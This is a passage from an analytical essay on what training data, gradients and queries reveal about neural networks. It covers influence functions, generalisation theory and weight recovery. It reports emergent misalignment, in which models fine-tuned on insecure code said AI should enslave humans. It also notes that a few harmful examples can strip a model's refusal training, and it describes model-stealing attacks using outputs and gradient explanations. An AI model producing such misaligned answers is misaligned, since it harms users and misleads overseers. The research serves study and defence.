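| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions aren't fragile, but accurately estimate a different target from the one people had assumed. The table supports this, though the close agreement is less impressive than it looks because the new target was designed to include the first three sources of disagreement. The new target is still useful for finding mislabelled examples, but less useful for finding out whether a model would have refused to be shut down if a certain novel had been missing from its training data. Grosse and colleagues tested their approximations against this target rather than retraining, and they expect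 influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a network during training.

Later tests on language models have had mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two chat models on mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples. They checked whether the example with the highest influence on a harmful answer was itself harmful. When half the examples were harmful, the three gradient-based methods picked a harmful one 82% to 95% of the time. When only 8% were harmful, they did so at most 21% of the time, and for one model two of the methods almost never did. Comparing the models' activations on the training example and the answer found a harmful example at least 96% of the time.

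Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones, and didn't check by removing examples one by one. The assumption is reasonable, given how little the ordinary examples changed the models' behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) instead retrained small language models on controlled selections of text. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

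### Similar gradients and similar answer formats

Many methods leave out the Hessian and compare gradients directly, as in the formula for the side effects of one training step. TracIn, for example, adds up the dot products of two examples' gradients at several points during training. Two examples with similar gradients do not necessarily require the same skill.

Kim, Jung and colleagues tested this in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (September 2026) by varying the task and the answer format separately. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading, school mathematics, science and code. They rewrote each set in seven answer formats, such as "True/False", multiple choice from A to D, and JSON, a standard format for structured data. They then computed the gradient for each answer and measured the similarity between gradients by the cosine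 of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Gradients for individual examples are noisy, so Kim and colleagues divided the average cosine between gradients from two datasets by the typical cosine within each dataset. If the average cosine within each dataset were 0.1, a cosine of 0.04 between the datasets would become 0.4. After this correction, different tasks with the same kind of answer had a similarity of about 0.4, while the same task with different kinds of answer had a similarity of about 0. A mathematics question with a lettered answer therefore had a gradient more like that of a trivia question with a lettered answer than that of the same mathematics question in true-or-false form. Kim and colleagues found this in eight models from four families, at every stage of training they examined.

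They also examined the data chosen by LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning examples by gradient similarity. When the target was a multiple-choice test, examples with lettered answers were 3.7 times as common in LESS's selection as in the available data, although the LESS paper says the method looks beyond surface form to find examples of the necessary reasoning.

The gradients correctly show that a training step that makes a model more likely to answer with a single letter can lower its loss on other lettered questions, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such data often improve benchmark scores. But it is a mistake to infer that examples share a skill because their gradients point in a similar direction. Kim and colleagues tested only plain gradient similarity between fine-tuning examples, so their results don't contradict the abstract themes that Grosse and colleagues found in pretraining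 text using the Hessian. The results are still a reason to vary the format before interpreting such themes.

### Training on insecure code

Belrose and Pope's claim that gradients allow control without understanding requires only that training produces the behaviour developers want, so it doesn't depend on any of these methods for explaining training. There is good evidence that fine-tuning reliably changes the behaviour it targets. Li and colleagues found that a small number of harmful examples could undo most of a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests, even when ordinary examples far outnumbered them. They trained only a small set of added weights, which takes much less computation than training the whole model. The result shows that gradients also give this control to people who want to remove a model's safeguards.

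The best-known evidence against the claim comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The models learned to write insecure code, as intended, but they also gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of open-ended questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. A later version of the paper in Nature reports rates as high as 50% for some models.

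Two controls help narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the change, and it also mattered whether the user had asked for it.

Every training step lowered the loss on the code examples, so training succeeded by the measure used to compute the gradient. The changes in answers to other questions were a side effect, like the new output at (1, 2.1) in the small network. A developer with the weights could have estimated this effect for a particular question and answer, but only after suspecting that training on bad code might affect answers about AI and humanity.

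One defence of control by training is that developers can correct such problems once they notice them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a model's good behaviour. This defence is fair for behaviour that tests reveal, but it makes control depend on how good the tests are.

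### Tracing the change

Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found a "toxic persona" feature that had become more active. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. These interventions are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. They also suggest that the change was so broad because fine-tuning had strengthened a feature that already represented bad characters in text.

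*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, used a similar approach to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's traits, such as malice or sycophancy. The researchers found a direction for each trait by taking the model's average activations when it showed the trait and subtracting its average activations when it didn't. The distance that fine-tuning moved the activations along this direction correlated strongly with the increase in the trait. The researchers could also use the direction to flag risky training data before fine-tuning. The method only works for traits that someone has thought to measure.

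Weight gradients can help trace a change in a model's behaviour back to its training data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compared the gradients of insecure-code examples with those of harmful answers that the fine-tuned models gave to other prompts. The insecure-code gradients were more similar to the harmful-answer gradients than those of closely matched secure code were. Both kinds of example consist of code, so the greater similarity is harder to attribute to format alone. The comparison requires a collection of harmful answers, so it can only begin after someone has found the problem.

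*Concept Influence* (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on misalignment, then removed some and retrained the models to check the ranking. Even among examples with the same label, some made models worse than others did. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that training on examples with higher influence scores led to more misalignment, and training on those with lower scores led to less. But the most influential examples differed between models, and the researchers couldn't find a convincing explanation for why they mattered. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, but selecting data by those qualities worked less well than selecting it by score. The scores could help a developer choose which examples to remove to reduce misalignment, but they don't reveal what the model learned from those examples.

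## How much do a few outputs reveal about a function?

If someone can only query a function, what they can infer about untried inputs depends on the hypothesis class, which is the set of functions they consider possible before seeing any outputs.

A function that turns ten bits (zeros or ones) into one bit has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs and can give either output for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. Each new input tested rules out half of the functions that remain. After 100 tests, 2⁹²⁴ functions still fit, and on any untried input exactly half of them give 0 and half give 1. Even after 1,023 tests, two functions remain, and they give different outputs for the last input.

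Now suppose we know the function is a parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in some fixed subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are only 1,024 parities on ten bits, one for each subset, and ten outputs can identify the right one. The easiest way is to try the ten inputs that contain a single 1, since each output shows whether that bit is in the subset.

Any ten inputs also work if they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The combination of two inputs has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match, and its parity follows from theirs. For example, if 1100000000 gives 1 and 0110000000 gives 0, then 1010000000 must give 1. It takes 11.6 random inputs on average to get ten independent ones.

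Any ten outputs on independent inputs fit exactly one parity, so these ten don't show that the function is a parity. Only further outputs can test that assumption. A function chosen at random would match the parity on 20 more inputs about once in a million times. But a function that differs from the parity on just one input would match it on all 20 about 98% of the time, much as f and g look the same on inputs below 5.

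### No free lunch, and grue emeralds

The even split among the remaining functions is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. If every possible function is equally likely to be the true one, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on inputs they haven't seen. For functions with a one-bit output, that accuracy is 50%.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) illustrates the theorem with two scientists who test learning methods on held-back data. The first then uses the method that did best, and the second uses the one that did worst. Functions for which the second scientist predicts better are hard to construct. But if each function is weighted by the size of the advantage, there must be as many of these as functions for which the first scientist predicts better.

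Learning can still work in practice. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the theorem treats random data as no less likely than structured data, which contradicts experience. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full table of their outputs, so an average over all of them is mostly over noise. The theorem does show that every successful learning method needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the same examples.

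The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a related point in 1955 with his "new riddle of induction". Call something "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colours for the emeralds that nobody examines before then.

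Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. In English, only "grue" needs a date in its definition, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, raise the same difficulty for measuring simplicity by description length, because a different encoding can make a short description long.

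### How many examples are enough

If the true function belongs to a finite class H, one can calculate how many random examples are enough to learn it approximately. Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad function fits one random example with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). Since there are at most |H| bad functions, the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

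m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every function in the class that fits them all is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 993 examples for the 1,024 parities and about 71,000 for all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions. Only 1,024 inputs exist, so a sample of 71,000 would contain many repeats and leave nothing to learn. If all inputs are equally likely, about 4,700 random draws already cover 99% of them.

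The bound is also much higher than necessary for parities, since a dozen random inputs usually identify the right one. It is so high because it has to hold for every class of 1,024 functions and every way of drawing inputs. It depends on the number of functions in the class, not their simplicity, so it would still be 993 examples if all 1,024 functions were extremely complicated.

Most importantly, the bound assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose the tenth bit is 1 in only one input in a thousand. The chance that it is 0 in all 993 examples is 37%, and in that case nobody can tell from the examples whether it belongs to the subset. A wrong guess causes an error on only one input in a thousand if the distribution stays the same, but on every input if the distribution changes so that the tenth bit is always 1.

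For infinite classes, a measure of capacity, or how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels, replaces ln|H|. Capacity can differ greatly from the number of adjustable constants. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the curves sin(αx), which have only one constant, α. There are arbitrarily large sets of points where, for any choice of signs, some value of α gives the curve the chosen sign at every point.

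### Networks that can fit random labels

This calculation isn't useful for the handwritten-digit network described earlier. If each of its 1.8 million weights is stored in 32 bits, the network can represent at most 2 to the power of 57.6 million functions, and the formula gives about four billion examples. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, yet networks of this kind typically classify about 98% of new digits correctly.

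A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues counts against the explanation that training can reach only a small part of this enormous class. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount that Zhang's team gave the images in a standard collection random labels and trained ordinary image classifiers on them. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, which they couldn't have done if training reached only a small class of functions, and failed on new images, as expected. With the correct labels, the same networks did well on new images, and only slightly worse when the researchers switched off the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

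Training error is also a poor guide to error on new examples when a network fits every training label. Suppose random mistakes affect 10% of all labels. No function can then predict new labels with an average error below 10%. The network's training error is zero, so its error on new examples is at least ten percentage points higher, however much training data it has.

### Double descent

Statisticians traditionally expected a model with too many adjustable constants to fit the noise in its training data and predict badly. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a different pattern, which they called double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new examples falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit all the training examples. If the model gets larger still, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

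A small linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the true output is the average of two features. The training data contain two examples, with features (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). The outputs should be 1 and 1.005, but someone has written down 1.1 for the second example. A third, irrelevant feature is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second. The model then has to predict the output for (1, 0), with the third feature at 0. The right answer is 0.5.

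| Features the model uses | Best-fitting weights | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| The first two | −9 and 10 | −9 |
| All three | 0.50, 0.50 and 0.095 | 0.50 |

With two weights there is only one perfect fit, and its weights are large because they have to turn a difference of 0.01 between the features into a difference of 0.1 between the outputs. With three weights there are infinitely many perfect fits. The table shows the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent finds in a linear model if the weights start at zero. In this fit, the weight on the irrelevant feature fits most of the mistake, so the other two weights are almost exactly right.

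This example exaggerates how much an extra feature helps, but it shows why counting weights can mislead. Once many functions fit the training data perfectly, the error on new examples depends on which of them training selects.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that physicists had described double descent by 1989, and that Belkin and colleagues themselves found it in models other than neural networks. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that researchers understand about 95% of the phenomenon. The remaining problem is to explain when fitting noise is harmless, which the paper calls a big challenge for all but the simplest linear models.

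### A bias towards simple functions

A popular explanation for why networks generalise is that they favour simple functions even before training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven input bits, two layers of 40 ReLU units and a one-bit output. This network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

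Some functions appeared many times. If all the functions had been equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly not have produced the same one twice. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and is an estimated 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the least common. Most of that range is extrapolated, because nobody could draw enough weights to observe the rare functions. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression method could greatly shorten the table of their outputs.

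Half of the functions that fit the known outputs still give 1 on an untried input, and half give 0. But 1 is a good prediction if the functions that give 1 are a thousand times as likely as those that give 0. This holds only if the true function is also simple, and the small network generalised worse when its target function was more complex.

It is less clear that trained networks inherit the bias of random ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that training selects roughly at random from the weights that fit the data. They found that two variants of gradient descent behaved roughly this way on a small network, but acknowledged that the question needed much more work. As further support, Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew random weights until some fitted the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones, which suggests that gradient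 descent isn't the main source of the bias.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) proves that the bias towards simple functions disappears in an extreme "chaotic" limit, where all functions become equally likely. Moving networks towards chaotic behaviour also makes them generalise worse, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026). But *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which ReLU networks are too biased towards simple functions, and improves results by learning a different activation function for each dataset.

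### What the bounds guarantee

Wilson argues that old theorems already explain most of this. Preferring some members of a large hypothesis class is enough to prevent overfitting, which people used to do by restricting the class. His example is a polynomial of order 150, with penalties that grow steeply for higher powers of x. Its best fit to data that lie on a line is a line, yet it can also fit pure noise.

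The corresponding bound replaces the size of the class with a weight, P(h), that someone gives each function h before seeing the data. The weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ error on n training examples + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If every function has the same weight, 1/|H|, then ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H|. The weight can instead halve with every extra bit needed to store the function. If someone could compress the trained digit network to 1,000 bytes, the last term would be about 0.22 for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, so the network's error on new digits would be at most about 22 percentage points above its training error. Without compression, the term is about 18, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

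Researchers have obtained useful guarantees this way. Wilson reports an upper bound of 16.6% on the error rate of a network that has millions of weights and sorts photographs into ten classes. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations that rely on the simplicity of individual functions. Classical theorems link good generalisation to a small or inflexible class of functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links it to the simplicity of a single function. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle.

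Wilson's bound holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour long descriptions. It gives a good guarantee when a function with a large weight fits the data, but it doesn't explain why functions with short descriptions so often fit photographs and text. That depends on the world and on the encoding people chose.

### Networks as fitted curves

In *“Deep Learning” Is Function Approximation* (2024), the programmer Zack M. Davis argued that AI safety researchers should think of networks as fitted curves. He thought the word "training" encouraged readers to imagine a wild animal that might turn on its owner. Statistics textbooks describe the process as adjusting the constants in a flexible formula until it fits a set of examples. On this view, to predict what the formula will do, one should look at the examples and at how the formula fills the gaps between them.

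Davis was responding partly to Yudkowsky's warning that training on a loss doesn't make a system represent that loss internally and pursue it in new situations. Davis agreed, but didn't see why anyone would expect it to. A line fitted by minimising squared errors doesn't contain the idea of minimising squared errors. Davis wrote that "the model is the dataset", because the loss only determines how the line depends on the data. It therefore makes no sense to ask what a loss implies without specifying the data.

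He thought a network could generalise exactly as its developers expected and still be unsafe, if they had chosen the wrong function to approximate. Suppose they train a network to predict how much money each action will add to a bank account, then search for the actions with the highest predictions. If theft would add the most money, the system will steal.

Some commenters on the essay objected that calling a network a function approximator doesn't rule anything out. The writer Gwern pointed out that programs and agents are also functions, so a network that can approximate any function can approximate a dangerous one. Davis had already conceded that a network might contain an agent, but thought it more likely that someone would deliberately build an agent with networks as components. The objection therefore refutes any claim that function approximators must be harmless, but it doesn't refute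 Davis's estimate of what is likely, for which he gave little evidence.

Another commenter complained that the phrase ignores how a network computes its function. Considering possible replies to a move helps in chess, so training that rewards good moves might produce a network that searches ahead. In unfamiliar positions, that network may choose very different moves from one that has memorised typical responses. The method matters for predicting behaviour because examples cover only a few inputs, and the method determines the outputs on the rest. It wouldn't matter if the two networks gave the same output on every input.

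The claim that "the model is the dataset" has the same weakness, because training data fix a network's outputs on the training examples at most, and its outputs on other inputs depend on the inductive bias. Davis's advice works well for inputs that resemble the data, but it would have been less useful to someone reading 6,000 examples of insecure code to predict whether a model trained on them would call for AI to enslave humans.

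### Sparse parity and protein folding

One commenter agreed that networks need a preference for simple functions, but argued that nobody has found a notion of simplicity that matches what networks learn. Such a notion would have to explain why sparse parity with noise is hard to learn and protein folding isn't.

In sparse parity with noise, the output is 1 if an odd number of a few relevant input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, with occasional mistakes. If the relevant bits are the first, third and ninth, then 101000001 gives 1, because all three are 1. A tiny circuit can compute this, but nobody knows a fast way to learn it from random examples when there are many bits. In contrast, networks learned from noisy data to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, after scientists had spent decades looking for rules to do so.

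Sparse parity is hard to learn because of the computation it takes, not the number of examples. If ten out of 1,000 bits matter, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible subsets, and the finite-class bound shows that about 5,700 examples are enough when there is no noise. A computer can then find the subset quickly by solving the examples as linear equations. This method fails with noise because it adds many equations together, and their errors accumulate until the results are no better than chance. Checking every subset would still work, but it would take about 2.6 × 10²³ checks.

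Gradients provide little guidance because the parity of nine of the ten relevant bits matches the parity of all ten only half the time. A network that uses nine of them therefore predicts no better than one that uses none.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) summarises earlier work which found that standard networks learn sparse parities in a number of training steps that grows roughly as a power of the number of bits. The exponent increases with the size of the subset of bits that determines the parity, so the problem quickly becomes impractical for larger subsets. The commenter therefore went too far in claiming that networks need exponential size to learn sparse parities.

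Paren trained two small networks, a transformer and a plain layered network, on parities of half the input bits. With 16 bits and 8,000 noiseless examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs, both learned the function perfectly. But when the transformer was trained on new examples at every step, it failed to learn parities of more than ten bits within the same 10,000 steps. The additional examples can only have provided more information about the function, so the failure was in the training.

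The plain network did better on long parities and the transformer on noisy ones. This suggests that a function can be easy for one kind of network and hard for another, although the two networks also differed in size and training settings. So a single measure of simplicity might not be enough.

Someone replying to the commenter suggested that parity is harder than it sounds, since every mistake reverses the answer and a small circuit can still be hard to find among countless others, and that protein folding may be easier than it sounds, since evolution solved it. Both suggestions are plausible, but they came after people knew which of the two problems networks could learn. The commenter worried that, unless people defined simplicity in advance, they could explain even a catastrophe afterwards by saying that seeking power must have been the simpler function.

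The commenter also claimed that all published bounds for deep learning are vacuous in practice. The 16.6% bound is a counterexample, but it applies only to photographs from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't remove this worry about unfamiliar situations.

Sparse parity is hard partly because the learner has to use random examples. Another commenter noted that flipping one bit at a time and watching whether the answer changes would help, but ordinary training doesn't let a network choose its examples. Someone who can choose the inputs can find the subset among 1,000 bits with 1,001 queries, whatever its size, if there is no noise. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, repeating every query 25 times and taking the most common answer will almost always find it too.

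## Can outputs alone recover the network that produced them?

Someone who can choose the inputs can identify a parity function on 1,000 bits with 1,001 queries, but only because they already know that the function is a parity. Similarly, someone who knows enough about what kind of neural network they are querying can sometimes recover its weights as well as the function it computes.

### Machines of unknown size

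In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and watching its outputs. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. Each press moves the machine to a new state, which determines the output. He proved that, for any finite experiment, some other machine would produce the same outputs but behave differently in a longer experiment.

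Suppose a machine has one button and outputs 0 after each of 1,000 presses. It may have a single state and output 0 forever, or it may have slightly more than 1,000 states, count the presses and output 1 on the next one. If the experimenter knows that the machine has at most ten states, ten zeros are enough. By then, the machine has either visited all its states or started to repeat, so it will always output 0.

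The same problem arises with ReLU networks. Someone could add three units to a network with one input:

1000 × (ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6))

This adds a spike that reaches 100 at x = 0.5 and is exactly 0 below 0.4 and above 0.6. Testing only whole numbers would never reveal it. Testing more inputs leaves smaller gaps, but a narrower spike can fit in any of them. A finite number of queries can therefore identify a network only if something else is known, such as a limit on its size.

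### A complete record of the outputs

Knowing a network's output for every input, instead of a finite number of them, reveals much more about the network. In *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994), the mathematician Charles Fefferman studied layered networks whose activation function is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. He proved that if two typical networks of this kind give the same output for every input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer, and essentially the same weights.

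The word "essentially" is needed because two kinds of change to a network never affect its output. One is reordering the units in a layer along with their weights. The other is reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, which cancel out because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

The theorem excludes some exceptional networks, and Fefferman and Markel explain why it has to in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. If every weight is zero, the output is constant and the biases of the earlier layers don't affect it. If two units have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so outgoing weights of 3 and 4 give the same output as 2 and 5. Almost all networks have neither of these problems.

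The proof extends the network's function to complex numbers, where tanh goes to infinity at evenly spaced points. If a unit outputs tanh((2t + 1)/2) for an input t, its output goes to infinity when 2t + 1 is an odd multiple of πi, where i is the square root of −1. These points lie π apart on a vertical line through −0.5. For a unit with weight w and bias b, which outputs tanh((wt + b)/2), the points are 2π/|w| apart on a line through −b/w, so they determine w and b apart from their signs. In each later layer, infinitely many such points crowd around those from the layer before, so the number of levels of crowding gives the number of layers.

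Fefferman's theorem shows that only one network fits the complete record of outputs, but it gives no practical way to find that network from measurements. The complete record contains infinitely many outputs, each with infinitely many digits. Adding a tanh unit whose output is multiplied by 10⁻¹² changes no score by more than 10⁻¹², so a person who reads scores to seven decimal places would almost never notice the extra unit.

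### What kinks reveal about weights

ReLU networks don't require complex numbers, because each unit can leave a kink at an ordinary input. Suppose a person knows that a network has one input and adds up the outputs of two ReLU units, with no final bias. Its formula, which they don't know, is

y = 3 × ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(8 − 2x)

They try six inputs:

| Inputs | Outputs | Slope between them | Line through both points |
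| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 and 0 | 10 and 8 | −2 | 8 − 2x |
| 2 and 3 | 7 and 8 | 1 | 5 + x |
| 5 and 6 | 12 and 15 | 3 | 3x − 3 |

Two units can produce at most two kinks, so the six outputs fit only these three lines. The lines meet at x = 1 and x = 4, where the slope rises by 3 and by 2. A unit v × ReLU(wx + b) changes the slope at its kink by v|w|, so v|w| is 3 for one unit and 2 for the other.

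The kinks don't show on which side each unit is active, but the slope on the far left does. It would be 0 if both units were active only to the right of their kinks, −3 if only the unit at 1 were active to the left, and −5 if both were. The measured slope is −2, which means that only the unit at 4 is active to the left. The network is therefore

y = 3 × ReLU(x − 1) + 2 × ReLU(4 − x)

This gives the same output as the original for every x, although the second unit has different weights. No query could show whether that unit's incoming and outgoing weights are −2 and 1 or −1 and 2, because multiplying the incoming weight and the bias by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

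With several inputs, each kink extends along a boundary, and the gradients on its two sides differ by the unit's outgoing weight times its list of incoming weights. For y = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), the gradient is (6, −3) on one side and (0, 0) on the other. The difference equals 3 × (2, −1), but also 1.5 × (4, −2), which gives the equivalent network y = 1.5 × ReLU(4x₁ − 2x₂). The units in each layer can also be reordered without changing the outputs. The handwritten-digit network, with layers of 2,000 and 128 units, has about 10⁵⁹⁵¹ such orderings.

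### Deeper layers

The output of a deep network has kinks from every layer, so recovering the network requires working out which layer each kink came from. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed how to do this from the shape of the boundary where each unit switches on or off. A first-layer unit has a flat boundary because its sum is a fixed combination of the inputs. The sum in a second-layer unit also depends on which first-layer units are active, so its boundary is flat until it crosses the boundary of a first-layer unit, where it bends. The size of the bend depends on the weight between the two units.

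Rolnick and Körding proved that the boundaries where hidden units switch on or off determine the number of layers and units and all the weights of the hidden layers, apart from order and scale, in almost every ReLU network that meets two conditions. The network must have a different linear formula on each side of every boundary, and the boundaries of any two connected units must cross. They also gave an algorithm that finds the boundaries using outputs alone.

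In experiments, the algorithm recovered the first layer of trained and untrained networks very accurately, including networks that took all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit as input. The number of queries grew in proportion to the number of first-layer units. The algorithm recovered second layers only in small networks with ten first-layer units, and it sometimes missed a few of the second-layer weights.

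Some weights have no effect on any output, so no method could recover them from queries. Suppose a second-layer unit outputs

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) + w × ReLU(x − 5))

The term with w matters only when x is above 5, where the rest of the sum is below −4. If w is 1 or less, the sum stays negative and the unit outputs 0. The network therefore behaves the same whether w is 1, 0 or −100. The phrase "almost every network" excludes only rare coincidences, so it doesn't exclude a range of weights like this. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that such a range can break their assumption about boundaries crossing.

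### How many queries a gradient saves

A complete record of a network's outputs determines its input gradients, so in principle the gradients add no information. But they can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to recover the network. For example, finding the 784 weights of a linear model with 784 inputs and no bias takes 784 outputs but only one input gradient, because the entries of that gradient are the weights.

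*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Suppose there are d inputs and h hidden units. If the units' incoming weights are linearly independent, a number of gradient queries proportional to h log h, plus a similar number of output queries, is enough to find, with high probability, a network that gives the same output everywhere. With outputs alone, the number of queries must be at least proportional to d × h.

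Counting the unknowns shows roughly why access to gradients reduces the number of queries by a factor of about d, the number of inputs. A network with h hidden units has dh + h unknown weights. An output supplies one number and a gradient supplies d. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, there are 78,500 unknowns, so recovering them takes tens of thousands of outputs, but perhaps only a few hundred gradients. Someone who has only outputs can use the same method by estimating each gradient with finite differences, which takes about d queries per gradient.

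The theorem covers fewer networks than Rolnick and Körding's. It requires the hidden units' incoming weights to be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more units than inputs. This rules out the digit network, which has 784 input pixels and 2,000 units in its first layer. The digit network also has a second hidden layer, and Milli and colleagues left open whether their result extends to deeper networks.

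For larger networks, a copy was trained to match the original's outputs, or its outputs and gradients together. A copy of a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries using outputs alone. On small colour photographs, the same type of network needed 100 gradient queries or 10,000 output queries. But for two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy only about tenfold.

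Part of the reduction in queries comes from each gradient containing more numbers than an ordinary answer. Ten gradients, each for one digit's score, contain 7,840 numbers, not far below the 10,000 probabilities in 1,000 ordinary answers. For the deeper networks, a gradient with 3,072 entries was only about as useful for training a copy as ten ordinary answers, which contain 100 probabilities, so each number in the gradient was apparently much less useful than a probability.

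These experiments also measured the copies' accuracy, which is a weaker standard than recovering the original network. A copy that classifies 95% of digits correctly may have entirely different weights from the original and disagree with it on unusual images. When Milli and colleagues queried the network with random noise, a copy trained on 10 gradients classified 84% of real digits correctly, while one trained on 10,000 outputs classified 71% correctly.

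The results are a problem for companies that want to explain their models' decisions but keep the models secret, because returning a saliency map with each decision would make the model much easier to copy. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad made practically no difference in the experiments. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, some later methods can copy a model without any of its training data. Most of these methods estimate the model's gradients by making repeated queries, but MEGEX takes them directly from the explanations.

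### Rounding, noise and the size of the network

Rounding can easily hide a kink where the slope changes only slightly. If the slope changes by 0.0001 at one kink and the next kink is 0.001 away, ignoring the first changes the output by at most 0.0000001 before the second. That is about the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1. A network's owner can also add noise to the outputs, which Rolnick and Körding say is enough to defeat their method. If a system reports only the winning class, most queries reveal no slope.

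Recovering arbitrary weights for the digit network would take at least about 180,000 queries if each answer gives ten 32-bit scores. The weights take up 57.6 million bits at 32-bit precision, and each answer contains at most 320 bits. If the answer is only the winning digit, it contains at most 3.3 bits, and the minimum rises to about 17 million queries. Practical methods need more because some of the information in their answers overlaps.

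Language models raise a further difficulty, because nobody can change text gradually to look for a kink. It may still be possible to recover a part of the model that has a simple form. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's public interface to recover the unembedding, the last layer, which produces the logits, of two models, ada and babbage. The queries cost less than $20.

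The unembedding is vulnerable to recovery from outputs because it is linear and its input is much shorter than its output. Suppose a model had five tokens in its vocabulary and only two final activations. The five logits couldn't vary independently, since each would be a fixed weighted sum of the same two numbers. With enough outputs, someone could detect this pattern and work out the number of activations. Carlini and colleagues found 1,024 final activations in ada and 2,048 in babbage.

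They also found the number of final activations in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a more capable model, and estimated that recovering its whole unembedding would cost less than $2,000 in queries. As with ReLU networks, the recovered matrix isn't unique, because doubling every entry and halving the activations leaves the logits unchanged. The matrix also doesn't show how the earlier layers produce those activations, which is nearly all of the model's computation.

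### The same behaviour from a lookup table

The recovery theorems apply only if the system is known to be a certain type of network. Without that knowledge, even a complete record of its behaviour does not determine how it works. As an extreme example, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply (*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, 1981).

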